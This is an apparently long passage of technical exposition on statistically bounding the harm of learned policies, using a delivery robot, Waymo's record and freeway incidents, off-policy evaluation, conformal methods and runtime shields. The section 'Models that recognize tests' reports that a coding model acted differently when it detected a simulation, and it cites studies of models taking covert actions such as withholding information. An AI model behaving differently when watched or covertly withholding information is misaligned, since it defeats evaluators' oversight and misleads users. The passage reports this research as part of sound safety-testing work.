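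The experiments in that work also used simulated environments in place of the real world, so they test the statistics but not whether anyone can get a small gap between a simulation and a real street.

### Correcting simulated results with real ones

The company can also measure the gap one crossing at a time. In *paired replay*, engineers reconstruct a logged crossing in the simulator, run the same policy there, and compare the two outcomes. (Using old logs to judge a policy that would have acted differently requires other methods, such as reweighting.)

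*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small set of such pairs with a large number of simulated trials. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots using this estimate of the real average:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average result of $N$ simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real result $y_i$ and the simulated result $f_i$ in $n$ paired trials. If the simulator is too optimistic, the second term corrects the estimate by the right amount on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes it imprecise.

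Suppose the robot's simulator gives 0.4 hard brakings per 1,000 crossings over millions of trials. The company then replays 5,000 real crossings:

| | Hard braking in the simulator | None in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking on the street | 1 | 4 |
| None on the street | 1 | 4,994 |

There were 5 real harms and 2 simulated ones, so the correction is 3 in 5,000, or 0.6 per 1,000. The corrected estimate is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 per 1,000.

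To find its precision, we look at the differences. Four crossings have a difference of 1, one has a difference of −1, and the rest have none. The variance is therefore about 5/5,000, or 0.001, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{5{,}000}}\approx 0.00045$$

or about 0.45 per 1,000. Without the simulator, 5 harms in 5,000 crossings would also have given an estimate of 1.0 per 1,000 with a standard error of about 0.45. The simulation has added nothing, because the simulator didn't predict which crossings would go wrong.

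If it had flagged four of the five real harms and no other crossing, only one difference would remain. The standard error would fall to 0.2, the same as if the company had collected five times as many real crossings.

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes a bell-shaped distribution and gives a range of 0.12 to 1.88 per 1,000 for the real data. That approximation is rough with only five harms, and an exact calculation gives 0.32 to 2.33. Both ranges extend above the company's limit of 1.0, so the company hasn't shown that it meets the limit.

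### How much real testing a simulator saves

Developers can do slightly better by giving the simulated results less weight when they predict poorly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculate the variance of the estimate under the best weighting:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

Here $F$ is the real result, $n$ is the number of pairs, $k$ is the number of additional simulated trials, and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results on the same trials. As $k$ grows, $k/(k+n)$ approaches 1, so the variance can't fall below $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from real data alone. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore reduce the number of real trials needed by at most a quarter, however many simulated trials the developer runs.

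In the robot's 5,000 pairs, the correlation is about 0.32, so the best weighting cuts the standard error only from 0.45 to 0.42. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 real samples gave as much precision as 807 would have without simulation. But that test measured a distance, which has a useful value in every trial, whereas a rare harm gives the simulator very few events to predict.

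Badithela and colleagues report more modest savings for a real robot arm picking up toy kitchen objects. With 60 paired trials, they compared their intervals with those from real trials alone:

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
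| Same model, three easier positions | About −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include the hardest starting position. The simulation showed that this position was harder than the others, but it couldn't predict the small variations among the rest. This is a problem for using the method on a very safe system, because a policy's obvious failures disappear as it improves, and the ones that remain are harder to predict.

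The method also can't show that the system meets the collision limit. The company's 5,000 pairs would almost certainly contain no real collision, so the calculated correction would be zero or slightly negative. But by the rule of three, 5,000 crossings without a collision are compatible with a real collision rate of up to about 1 in 1,700, which is 6,000 times the limit.

### Models that recognize tests

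The statistics so far assume that a policy behaves the same way in a test as in use. Cursor's research lead has described a coding model that sometimes behaved differently because it could tell a simulated environment from a real one. Needham, Edkins and colleagues studied this ability more broadly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asking language models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have rated the one from the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

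Whether a model recognizes a test matters if that recognition changes its behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI varied how strongly models believed they were being tested. When this belief was stronger, the models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from the user.

For example, suppose a coding agent recognizes 80% of its tests as tests and never causes harm in the ones it recognizes. After 3,000 clean tests, its developer would apply the rule of three and report a harm rate below 1 in 1,000. But only the 600 tests the agent didn't recognize show how it behaves when it treats the work as real, and these support a bound of just 1 in 200. The developer doesn't know the 80% figure, so it can't easily correct for it.

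Paired trials can reveal an agent that behaves well in replay and badly with users, as long as the real trials come from ordinary use. The difference appears in the correction term, but only for harms frequent enough to occur in the real trials. The delivery robot's policy takes distances and speeds as input and is unlikely to represent whether it is being tested, although training could still teach it to exploit quirks of the simulator.

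### Driverless cars and the miles they need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The paper concluded that developers couldn't prove safety before release by test driving alone.

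Waymo has now covered almost that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
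| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These reductions are too large to be chance. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries over the same distance, and Waymo had about 3. The comparison depends on choices about the human figures. For instance, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to areas where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organization funded by insurers, still reached the same overall conclusion after classifying the crashes themselves. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

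Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. Crashes with serious injuries are also too rare to compare in some cities. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had none in 8.6 million miles, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Drivers with the average human crash rate would cover that distance without one about 15% of the time.

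### One record, many versions

Waymo's total mileage combines many software versions. The company says that dividing the miles by version would reduce statistical power, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that researchers often combine versions when they study features such as automatic braking. These are good reasons to combine versions when judging whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but a passenger riding today wants to know about the current version.

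Suppose a new version has 1.34 injury crashes per million miles, twice the usual rate, and drives 5 million miles before the next update. It would have about seven injury crashes instead of three or four. The extra crashes would hardly change the overall rate, because the record already contains roughly 180. The version's own miles wouldn't be conclusive either, because a version with the usual rate would have seven or more such crashes about 5% of the time. To show that it had a lower rate of serious injuries than human drivers, a single version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one.

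Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to approve new versions, and treats the crash figures only as a later check on whether those methods work. The simulated tests therefore have to detect a new version's faults before it is released, when there are no real miles to compare the results with.

Freeway incidents in 2026 showed how hard this is. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, in April six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it changed its operations. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway trips again, began installing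 a software fix on June 16, and resumed the trips on June 25.

On November 5, three more Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 in the Bay Area (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways six days later. Its Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy in late November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

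None of this would have lowered the safety record in the table, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. Five cars failed in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, so a calculation that treated those trips as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of several failures at once. Tests based on the April and May events could show that the fix worked in those situations, but not that it would work at the next closure with a different arrangement of cones. Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence the more often engineers reuse the same scenarios.

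Data from real use may also not show whether a fix worked. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after that update. Federal investigators are now examining whether the update failed. They can't tell from the number of violations alone, because a growing fleet encounters more school buses. They would also need to know how many buses the cars encountered before and after the update.

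## Bounding the harm of a proposed update from logged outcomes

The company wants to know whether July's policy is safe before putting it on real streets, so it can use June's log to estimate how that policy would have done. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and it requires that June's policy sometimes took the actions that July's policy would take. Adding a confidence bound to the estimate turns it into a test that an update must pass before release.

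### A test that can refuse an update

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe such a test. It guarantees a minimum average reward, but the same steps work for a maximum harm rate:

1. Split the log, with one fifth for choosing a policy and four fifths for testing it.
2. Use the smaller part to choose a single candidate.
3. Use the larger part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm rate.
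4. Release the candidate if the bound is within the tolerance. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

The split matters because a search through many policies tends to find one that looks safe by luck. If the company tested 20 unsafe candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Testing one candidate on fresh data keeps the chance at 5%. (Repeating the whole test every month raises it again, to as much as $k$ times 5% after $k$ tests, according to Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.)

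That 5% is the chance that an unsafe candidate passes, which is different from the chance that a released policy is unsafe. A company that proposed only unsafe updates would release about one in 20 of them, and every policy it released would be unsafe.

The candidate must also be a policy that can be evaluated from the log. Thomas and colleagues' search predicts whether each policy would pass the test, and it can limit how far the candidate moves from the old policy. For instance, if the old policy takes an action 40% of the time and the candidate may move at most halfway toward always or never taking it, the new probability must lie between 20% and 70%.

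In experiments with Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the strictest version of the test approved an improvement after 900 logged attempts. It approved a worse policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although the setting allowed up to 5%.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the idea to any harm that a user can measure. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

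$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive when that policy behaves unacceptably. For the robot, $g$ could be the hard-braking rate minus 0.001. The user only has to define the harm and choose $\delta$, and the algorithm's designer has to make sure the guarantee holds.

The Seldonian algorithm was tested in a detailed simulator of human metabolism, on a policy that calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The researchers warn against using the policies in clinics as they stand.

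### Reweighting June's log

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the robot makes one choice per crossing, whether to take the first gap in the traffic or wait for a longer one. June's policy chooses partly at random. In one kind of situation, it takes the first gap 20% of the time, while July's candidate would do so 60% of the time. June's log therefore has a third as many first-gap crossings in that situation as the candidate would have produced.

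The company can correct for this by giving each logged crossing a weight, the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}$$

A first-gap crossing gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a wait gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This is importance sampling again, but the samples now come from June's policy instead of the altered simulator.

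To see why it works, let $h(x,a)$ be the probability of hard braking when the robot takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The candidate's harm rate in that situation is

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)\,h(x,a)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}\,h(x,a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions that the old policy chose, and the log is a sample of exactly those actions. So the company can estimate the candidate's harm rate as

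$$\hat H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if a driver braked hard during crossing $i$ and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 such crossings, the robot took the first gap in 200, which led to 2 hard brakings, and waited in the other 800, which led to none. Weighting each hard braking by 3 gives an estimate of 6 per 1,000 crossings. A direct calculation gives the same rate, because the candidate would take the first gap in 600 crossings, and 1% of those would end in hard braking.

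### Two ways to bound the estimate

The company now sets aside 20,000 crossings for the test. Drivers braked hard in 4 of them, and each of those 4 has a weight of 3. The estimate is 12/20,000 = 0.0006, which is three times June's own rate but below the tolerance of 0.001. The variance of the weighted outcomes is about 4 × 9/20,000 = 0.0018. No crossing could have had a weight above 5.

An estimate from four events could easily be too low. *Hoeffding's inequality*, from 1963, is the source of the sampling correction used earlier for safe regions. For weighted outcomes, it gives this upper bound on the true rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

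$$\hat H + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $b$ is the largest possible value of a weighted outcome, which is 5. The formula ignores how rare large values are. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that takes this into account by using the sample variance $V$:

$$\hat H+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

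The largest value still appears, but the formula divides it by about $n$ instead of the square root of $n$, so its effect shrinks much faster as the log grows. At 95% confidence, and assuming that the estimate and the variance stay the same in a longer log, the bounds are:

| Crossings in the test | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.044 | 0.0036 | 0.001 |
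| 300,000 | 0.012 | 0.00095 | 0.001 |

With 20,000 crossings, the company has to keep June's policy, but with 300,000 the update passes under the Bernstein bound. To pass under Hoeffding's bound, it would need about 234 million crossings, which would take the fleet almost 1,000 years.

The fleet needs 15 months to make even 300,000 crossings, and almost four more to supply the fifth of the log that the company uses to choose the candidate. The log would then come from many monthly versions of the policy. The method allows this as long as the company recorded which version made each crossing and with what probability, because the company can then calculate each weight from the right version.

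Most of the Bernstein bound at 20,000 crossings comes from its last term, which contributes 0.0022 regardless of what happened in the log. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. Four hard brakings in 20,000 crossings give an exact upper bound of about 0.00046 on June's rate, and the rate under July's policy can be at most five times that, or 0.0023, which is still too high for approval. If July's policy had made the 20,000 crossings itself and forced 12 hard brakings, the exact bound would have been just low enough for approval. The company needs far more data because it wants to evaluate July's policy without exposing anyone to it.

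Many practitioners use approximate intervals, which require less data. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) says that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use a normal approximation in practice. With this approximation, the robot's update would pass after about 30,000 crossings.

That shortcut is riskier for harms than for rewards. Weighted outcomes usually include a few very large values, which a small sample tends to miss. The sample average is then too low, which makes a lower bound on reward cautious but can make an upper bound on harm too optimistic. If a log of 20,000 crossings contains no hard brakings, the average and variance are both zero, so the approximation gives an upper bound of zero, while the Bernstein bound is 0.0022.

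The log is still too small to verify that the update meets the collision limit. Even with no collisions, it would need about 430 million crossings to bring the Bernstein bound down to one in 10 million.

### Why long sequences defeat reweighting

A real robot makes many choices during a single crossing, and an early choice can cause harm later. The weight then has to cover the whole sequence, which means multiplying the ratios for all $T$ choices:

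$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

With the same probabilities as before, a sequence of 20 first-gap choices would have a weight of $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. Under June's policy, this happens about once in 95 trillion sequences. A typical sequence has 4 first-gap choices and 16 waits, and its weight is about 0.001. Almost every sequence therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few rare, heavily weighted sequences that the log probably doesn't contain.

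*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) measured the effect in Mountain Car with 20-step sequences. The largest possible weight was about 2.5 billion, but the largest weighted reward in 100,000 sequences was only about 316, and the average was 0.191. Because the true value must lie between 0 and 1, the lower bounds from Hoeffding's inequality (−5,831,000) and the empirical Bernstein bound (−129,703) were useless.

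They solved this by capping the weighted rewards, at about 100 in this case, which raised the lower bound to 0.154. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. The company can't use the same method for an upper bound on harm, because capping would remove some of the harm from the estimate.

They also tested the capped bound on advertising, in a simulator they built from a large company's website data. The new policy raised the click rate from 0.38% to 0.43%, and they needed about 2 million sequences to show that it beat the old one. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect that many in a week or two, but the robot fleet would need years.

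### Changing the policy only where data are plentiful

Another way to limit the risk is to let the candidate depart from the old policy only where the log has enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), or SPIBB, does this by counting how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. Among the remaining actions, it chooses the one with the best estimated outcome.

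For example, suppose the robot could also edge into the road. In one situation, June's policy crosses at the first gap 20% of the time, waits 70% of the time and edges forward 10% of the time. The log has hundreds of examples of crossing and waiting there but only four of edging forward. With a threshold of ten examples, SPIBB leaves edging forward at 10%, however good or bad those four attempts looked. It gives the other 90% to whichever of crossing and waiting did better.

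A variant lets the new policy drop a rarely tried action that looks bad, but not use such an action more often than the old policy did. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that this variant performs better in experiments, but the safety proof applies to the version that copies the old probabilities of rarely tried actions exactly. Under that proof, the new policy is, with high probability, at worst slightly worse than the old one, by a margin that depends on the threshold.

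A high threshold makes the guarantee strong but leaves little room for improvement. The 2019 experiments used a threshold of ten because it seemed the best compromise. Ten examples are very few for a rare harm, since ten trials without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to 26%. For the robot's braking limit, the rule of three would require about 3,000 harm-free trials of that one action in that one situation.

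SPIBB's original guarantee also concerns average reward, so a policy that is faster but causes more harm could still satisfy it. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) combines SPIBB with Seldonian constraints for problems with finitely many situations and actions. Counting also works badly with camera images, because the robot rarely sees the same image twice.

### A better average can hide people made worse off

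All these methods compare averages. Suppose the company finds that 40% of deliveries arrive on time under June's policy and 60% under July's. July's policy might have made an extra 20% of deliveries punctual without delaying any others. Or it might have made all the deliveries that would have been late under June's policy punctual, and all the punctual ones late. Both possibilities give the same averages, but in the second one 40% of customers are worse off.

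The *counterfactual harm rate* is the share of cases that end worse than they would have under a baseline policy. It is 0% in the first possibility and 40% in the second. The company cannot determine from any log which is true, because each delivery happens only once, under one policy. Even a perfect randomized experiment shows only the average outcome under each policy.

The averages do limit the answer. A delivery that July's policy harms has to be late under July's policy and on time under June's. The harm rate therefore can't exceed the share that is late under July's or the share that is on time under June's:

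$$\gamma=\min\{1-\mu_1,\;\mu_0\}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the rate of good outcomes under the new policy and $\mu_0$ the rate under the old one. Here both limits are 40%.

Dividing the cases into groups can sharpen this. Imagine that half of the deliveries take place by day and half by night:

| | On time under June's policy | On time under July's policy | Share that July's policy could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
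| Day | 30% | 95% | At most 5% |
| Night | 50% | 25% | 25% to 50% |

The overall averages are still 40% and 60%. But if the company uses July's policy only during the day, 72.5% of all deliveries arrive on time, and the policy harms at most 2.5% of all deliveries.

The company doesn't need to calculate counterfactual harm separately for hard braking. July's policy can make a crossing worse in this respect only by causing hard braking, so its counterfactual harm rate can't exceed its total hard-braking rate. A bound of 0.00095 on the total rate therefore applies to both. Counterfactual harm needs a separate calculation when bad outcomes are common, as in medicine, because the total rate can then be too high to give a useful limit.

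### Conformal policy learning

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a way to decide case by case whether to use a new option, while keeping the counterfactual harm rate below a chosen level $\alpha$. The simplest version starts from a randomized experiment. The robot company would toss a coin before each delivery to choose between June's policy and July's, then record whether the delivery was on time.

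One observed outcome can sometimes rule out harm. July's policy didn't harm a delivery that was on time under July's policy or late under June's. Every other delivery is *possibly harmed*.

The company would then proceed as follows:

1. On one part of the data, train a model to predict how likely each delivery is to be on time under each policy. Score the delivery by its predicted gain divided by its largest possible risk of harm, $\gamma$.
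2. On another part, keep only the deliveries whose outcome gives the tighter limit on harm. For example, where the model expects few late deliveries under July's policy, keep those that July's policy made.
3. For each new delivery, calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{possibly harmed deliveries that score at least as well}}{1+\text{deliveries kept}}$$

4. Use July's policy if $p$ is at most $\alpha$ and the model predicts a gain.

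With 999 deliveries kept and $\alpha$ at 2.5%, a new delivery gets July's policy if at most 24 possibly harmed deliveries score at least as well as it does.

This rule limits the chance that the new delivery gets July's policy and is harmed by it to at most 2.5%. Suppose we rank the kept deliveries and the new one together, putting those that July's policy would harm first, in order of their scores. The new delivery is equally likely to land at any rank, so it has at most a 2.5% chance of landing in the top 2.5%. A delivery that July's policy would harm can get that policy only if it lands there. Nobody knows which deliveries the policy would harm, but counting all those it might harm only makes $p$ larger and the rule more cautious.

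This argument does not depend on the model's predictions being right. In a randomized experiment, a poor model makes the rule less useful, but the guarantee still holds. With an accurate model and enough data, the rule approaches the best average outcome that any policy could achieve under the same worst-case limit on harm.

The guarantee limits harm as a share of all deliveries, including those June's policy still handles. If July's policy handled only 5% of deliveries, it could harm half of them and still meet the 2.5% limit.

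Jin and Egami tested conformal policy learning in simulations that they designed to have as much counterfactual harm as the averages allow. The method stayed close to the 10% limit. Three other methods exceeded it by a wide margin, including one that assumes good outcomes under the two options tend to occur together.

They also applied it to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. The control group had a neutral conversation with the chatbot. A good outcome meant that the person's belief score ended below 50, and harm meant missing that outcome when a neutral conversation would have produced it. For 667 people whom they had set aside for testing, with a limit of 2.5%, they estimated:

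| Rule | People given the persuasive chatbot | Good outcomes | Estimated limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| No one | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Conformal policy learning | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |

The rule kept most of the benefit while withholding the chatbot from 62 people. The harm figures estimate the most harm consistent with the data, so actual harm could be lower, and each has a standard error of about one percentage point. Giving everyone the chatbot might therefore have met the 2.5% limit too.

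### Harm over a sequence of decisions

Conformal policy learning handles one yes-or-no choice per case, while *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) handles a series of choices, as when a doctor adjusts a treatment every month. In the paper's opening example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

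Their method subtracts a penalty from each outcome before training:

$$R_t(a)=Y_t(a)-\beta\cdot \mathrm{HR}(X_t;a,a')$$

$Y_t(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$, and $\mathrm{HR}$ is the estimated probability that $a$ has a worse outcome than a reference action $a'$ for someone in state $X_t$. A larger $\beta$ makes the policy more cautious. Standard reinforcement learning can then use the adjusted outcomes.

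Li and colleagues assume how each patient's two possible outcomes are related, which lets them calculate a single harm rate where Jin and Egami get only a bound. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate depends on their averages, their spreads and the correlation $\rho$ between them. Suppose a treatment is better on average by one standard deviation. It harms 24% of patients if the outcomes are uncorrelated, 16% if the correlation is 0.5, and 31% if it is −1. The correlation cannot be estimated from data because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

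They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated harm rate of 0.268. Across three penalties and correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, the new method reduced this to between 0.065 and 0.130, and the average outcome fell by 6% to 19%. The harm rates are estimates that rely on the assumed relationship between outcomes. The results don't cover negative correlations, which would mean more harm.

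The method also has a weaker guarantee. Under several technical conditions, its harm approaches that of the best policy for the chosen penalty as the data grow. That policy may still harm more people than the developer would accept, so the developer has to adjust $\beta$ and check the result.

### What breaks these bounds

**Actions never tried.** Reweighting can't supply outcomes for actions that the old policy never took, such as the 500 crossings a month that July's update would make where June's policy always waited. If 1 in 20 of these ends in hard braking, the true rate rises by 0.00125, to 0.00185. The calculation omits this increase and would still give 0.00095 after 300,000 crossings.

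Thomas and colleagues prove in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that untried actions can only make the estimate too low. A lower bound on reward therefore remains valid, but an upper bound on harm may be too low. The company could instead put a lower bound on the share of crossings *without* hard braking, so that untried actions count against the update. But almost every crossing would then add its weight to the estimate, making it much noisier. If every crossing had a weight of 3 or 0.5, as in the earlier example, the company would need about 46 million crossings.

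It is easier to check the average weight, which should be close to 1. If the candidate takes untried actions in 2.5% of crossings, the average falls to about 0.975, and 20,000 crossings are usually enough to detect the drop. The company can then forbid those actions, as SPIBB would, or have the old policy try them occasionally, though that means taking short gaps in front of real cars.

**Hidden causes.** Reweighting assumes that nothing outside the record influenced both the action and the outcome. The company has an advantage over a hospital because it knows the probabilities its policy used, whereas doctors may choose treatments for reasons they don't write down. It loses this advantage if people intervene. If remote operators stopped three quarters of the dangerous first-gap crossings and the log recorded these as ordinary waits, the estimate would be right for July's policy with the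 same operators watching. Without them, hard braking from first-gap crossings could be four times as common as in the log.

Jin and Egami extend their method to data without randomization, but the guarantee then holds only approximately, for large samples. It requires that the data include everything that affected both which option people received and how they fared under it, and that the developer correctly model at least one of the two. When they deliberately got both models wrong in a simulation, the harm rate sometimes exceeded the limit, but only moderately.

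**Distribution shift.** The bounds apply to situations like those in the log. If 10% of the logged crossings took place at night and the company expects 30% in future, it can triple the weight of the night crossings and reduce the weight of the others. Jin and Egami describe a similar correction for their method. But tripling the night weights raises the largest possible weight from 5 to 15. Even if the estimate and the variance stayed the same, the Bernstein bound for 300,000 crossings would rise from 0.00095 to about 0.0012, and the update would fail.

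This correction works only if the mix of situations changes while each situation stays as dangerous as before. It doesn't help if drivers start to behave differently, perhaps in response to the robots. The company needs a long log to get a tight bound, but the oldest crossings in a 19-month log may no longer resemble crossings today. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that their guarantees are only approximate when the world changes, and note that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason.

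**Unrecorded harms.** If the robot's sensors detect only 60% of hard brakings, regardless of the robot's action, a bound of 0.00095 on recorded harm allows a true rate of almost 0.0016. A larger log would tighten the bound on recorded harm but would not reveal the missing 40%. The company could find missed brakings by comparing the log with footage from roadside cameras at a sample of crossings. This would still miss harms nobody had thought to define, such as a cyclist swerving into a parked car. The Seldonian framework explicitly offers no protection against such harms.

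## Checking each action while the system runs

A *runtime guard* is a separate component that checks each action just before the robot takes it and replaces any action it can't confirm is safe. With a guard, the company doesn't have to recalculate a harm bound for every new policy or limit what the policy can learn by keeping its parameters in a safe region. The guard can be small enough to verify even when the policy isn't. The company proves once that actions that pass the guard never break the safety rule, and the proof still holds after every update because it doesn't depend on the policy.

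The system that produces the guard's inputs must stay fixed too. If the guard gets its distances from a camera network that the company retrains every month, an update can make the guard miss cars even though its own code hasn't changed. The robot's guard therefore needs its own sensor, such as a radar, or a frozen copy of the network.

### Stopping distance as a veto

For the delivery robot, the guard can be a single formula. A driver who notices the robot keeps going for a reaction time $r$, and then needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop from speed $v$ at deceleration $b$. The guard vetoes a crossing unless the car's distance $d$ satisfies

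$$d > rv+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and gentle braking of 3 meters per second squared, the limit is 24 meters for a car traveling at 30 km/h and 53 meters at 50 km/h. If the policy proposes to cross in front of a car 40 meters away, the guard allows it if the car is traveling at 30 km/h but makes the robot wait if the car is traveling at 50 km/h.

This rule limits hard braking, but it relies on the driver seeing the robot. To be safe from a driver who doesn't, the robot has to clear the lane before the car arrives. Clearing the lane takes four seconds. In that time, a car that starts at 30 km/h and accelerates at 2 meters per second squared covers 49 meters, which is twice the distance the rule requires.

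### Shields built from an abstract model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to compute a guard automatically instead of deriving a formula by hand:

1. Write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, such as "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds".
2. Build an abstract model of the surroundings with finitely many states. It must allow everything the real surroundings can do, and may allow more.
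3. Treat the model as a game against the surroundings, and find every state from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the surroundings do.
4. During use, permit only actions that keep the system within those states.

Suppose the robot's abstract model records only how many seconds the robot still needs to clear the lane and how many seconds away the car is. Because the car may accelerate, the model allows it to come up to two seconds closer each second. With one second left in the lane, the robot is safe if the car is more than two seconds away. With two seconds left, the car must be more than four seconds away. At the curb, the robot needs four seconds to clear the lane, so the shield lets it start only if the car is more than eight seconds away.

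A check that looks only one step ahead can catch a danger too late to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

A shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or after it and correct unsafe choices. In both positions, it interferes only when an action could lead to harm in the abstract model. If that model is coarse, the shield can interfere often. The robot's model ignores speed, so the shield requires eight seconds even at 30 km/h, where the 49-meter rule requires about six. But the computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the abstract model, not on the size of the policy.

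### Barrier functions

A shield chooses among separate actions. Speed and steering vary continuously, and engineers often use a *control barrier function* for them. This is a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set. The guard permits an action only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h$$

for a constant $\gamma>0$. The safety margin $h$ may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

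Suppose the guard has vetoed a crossing and the robot must stop before the curb. It is $x$ meters from the edge, moving at speed $v$, and can brake at up to $B$. Its margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h=x-v^2/(2B)$. Working out the derivative turns the condition into a limit on the acceleration $a$:

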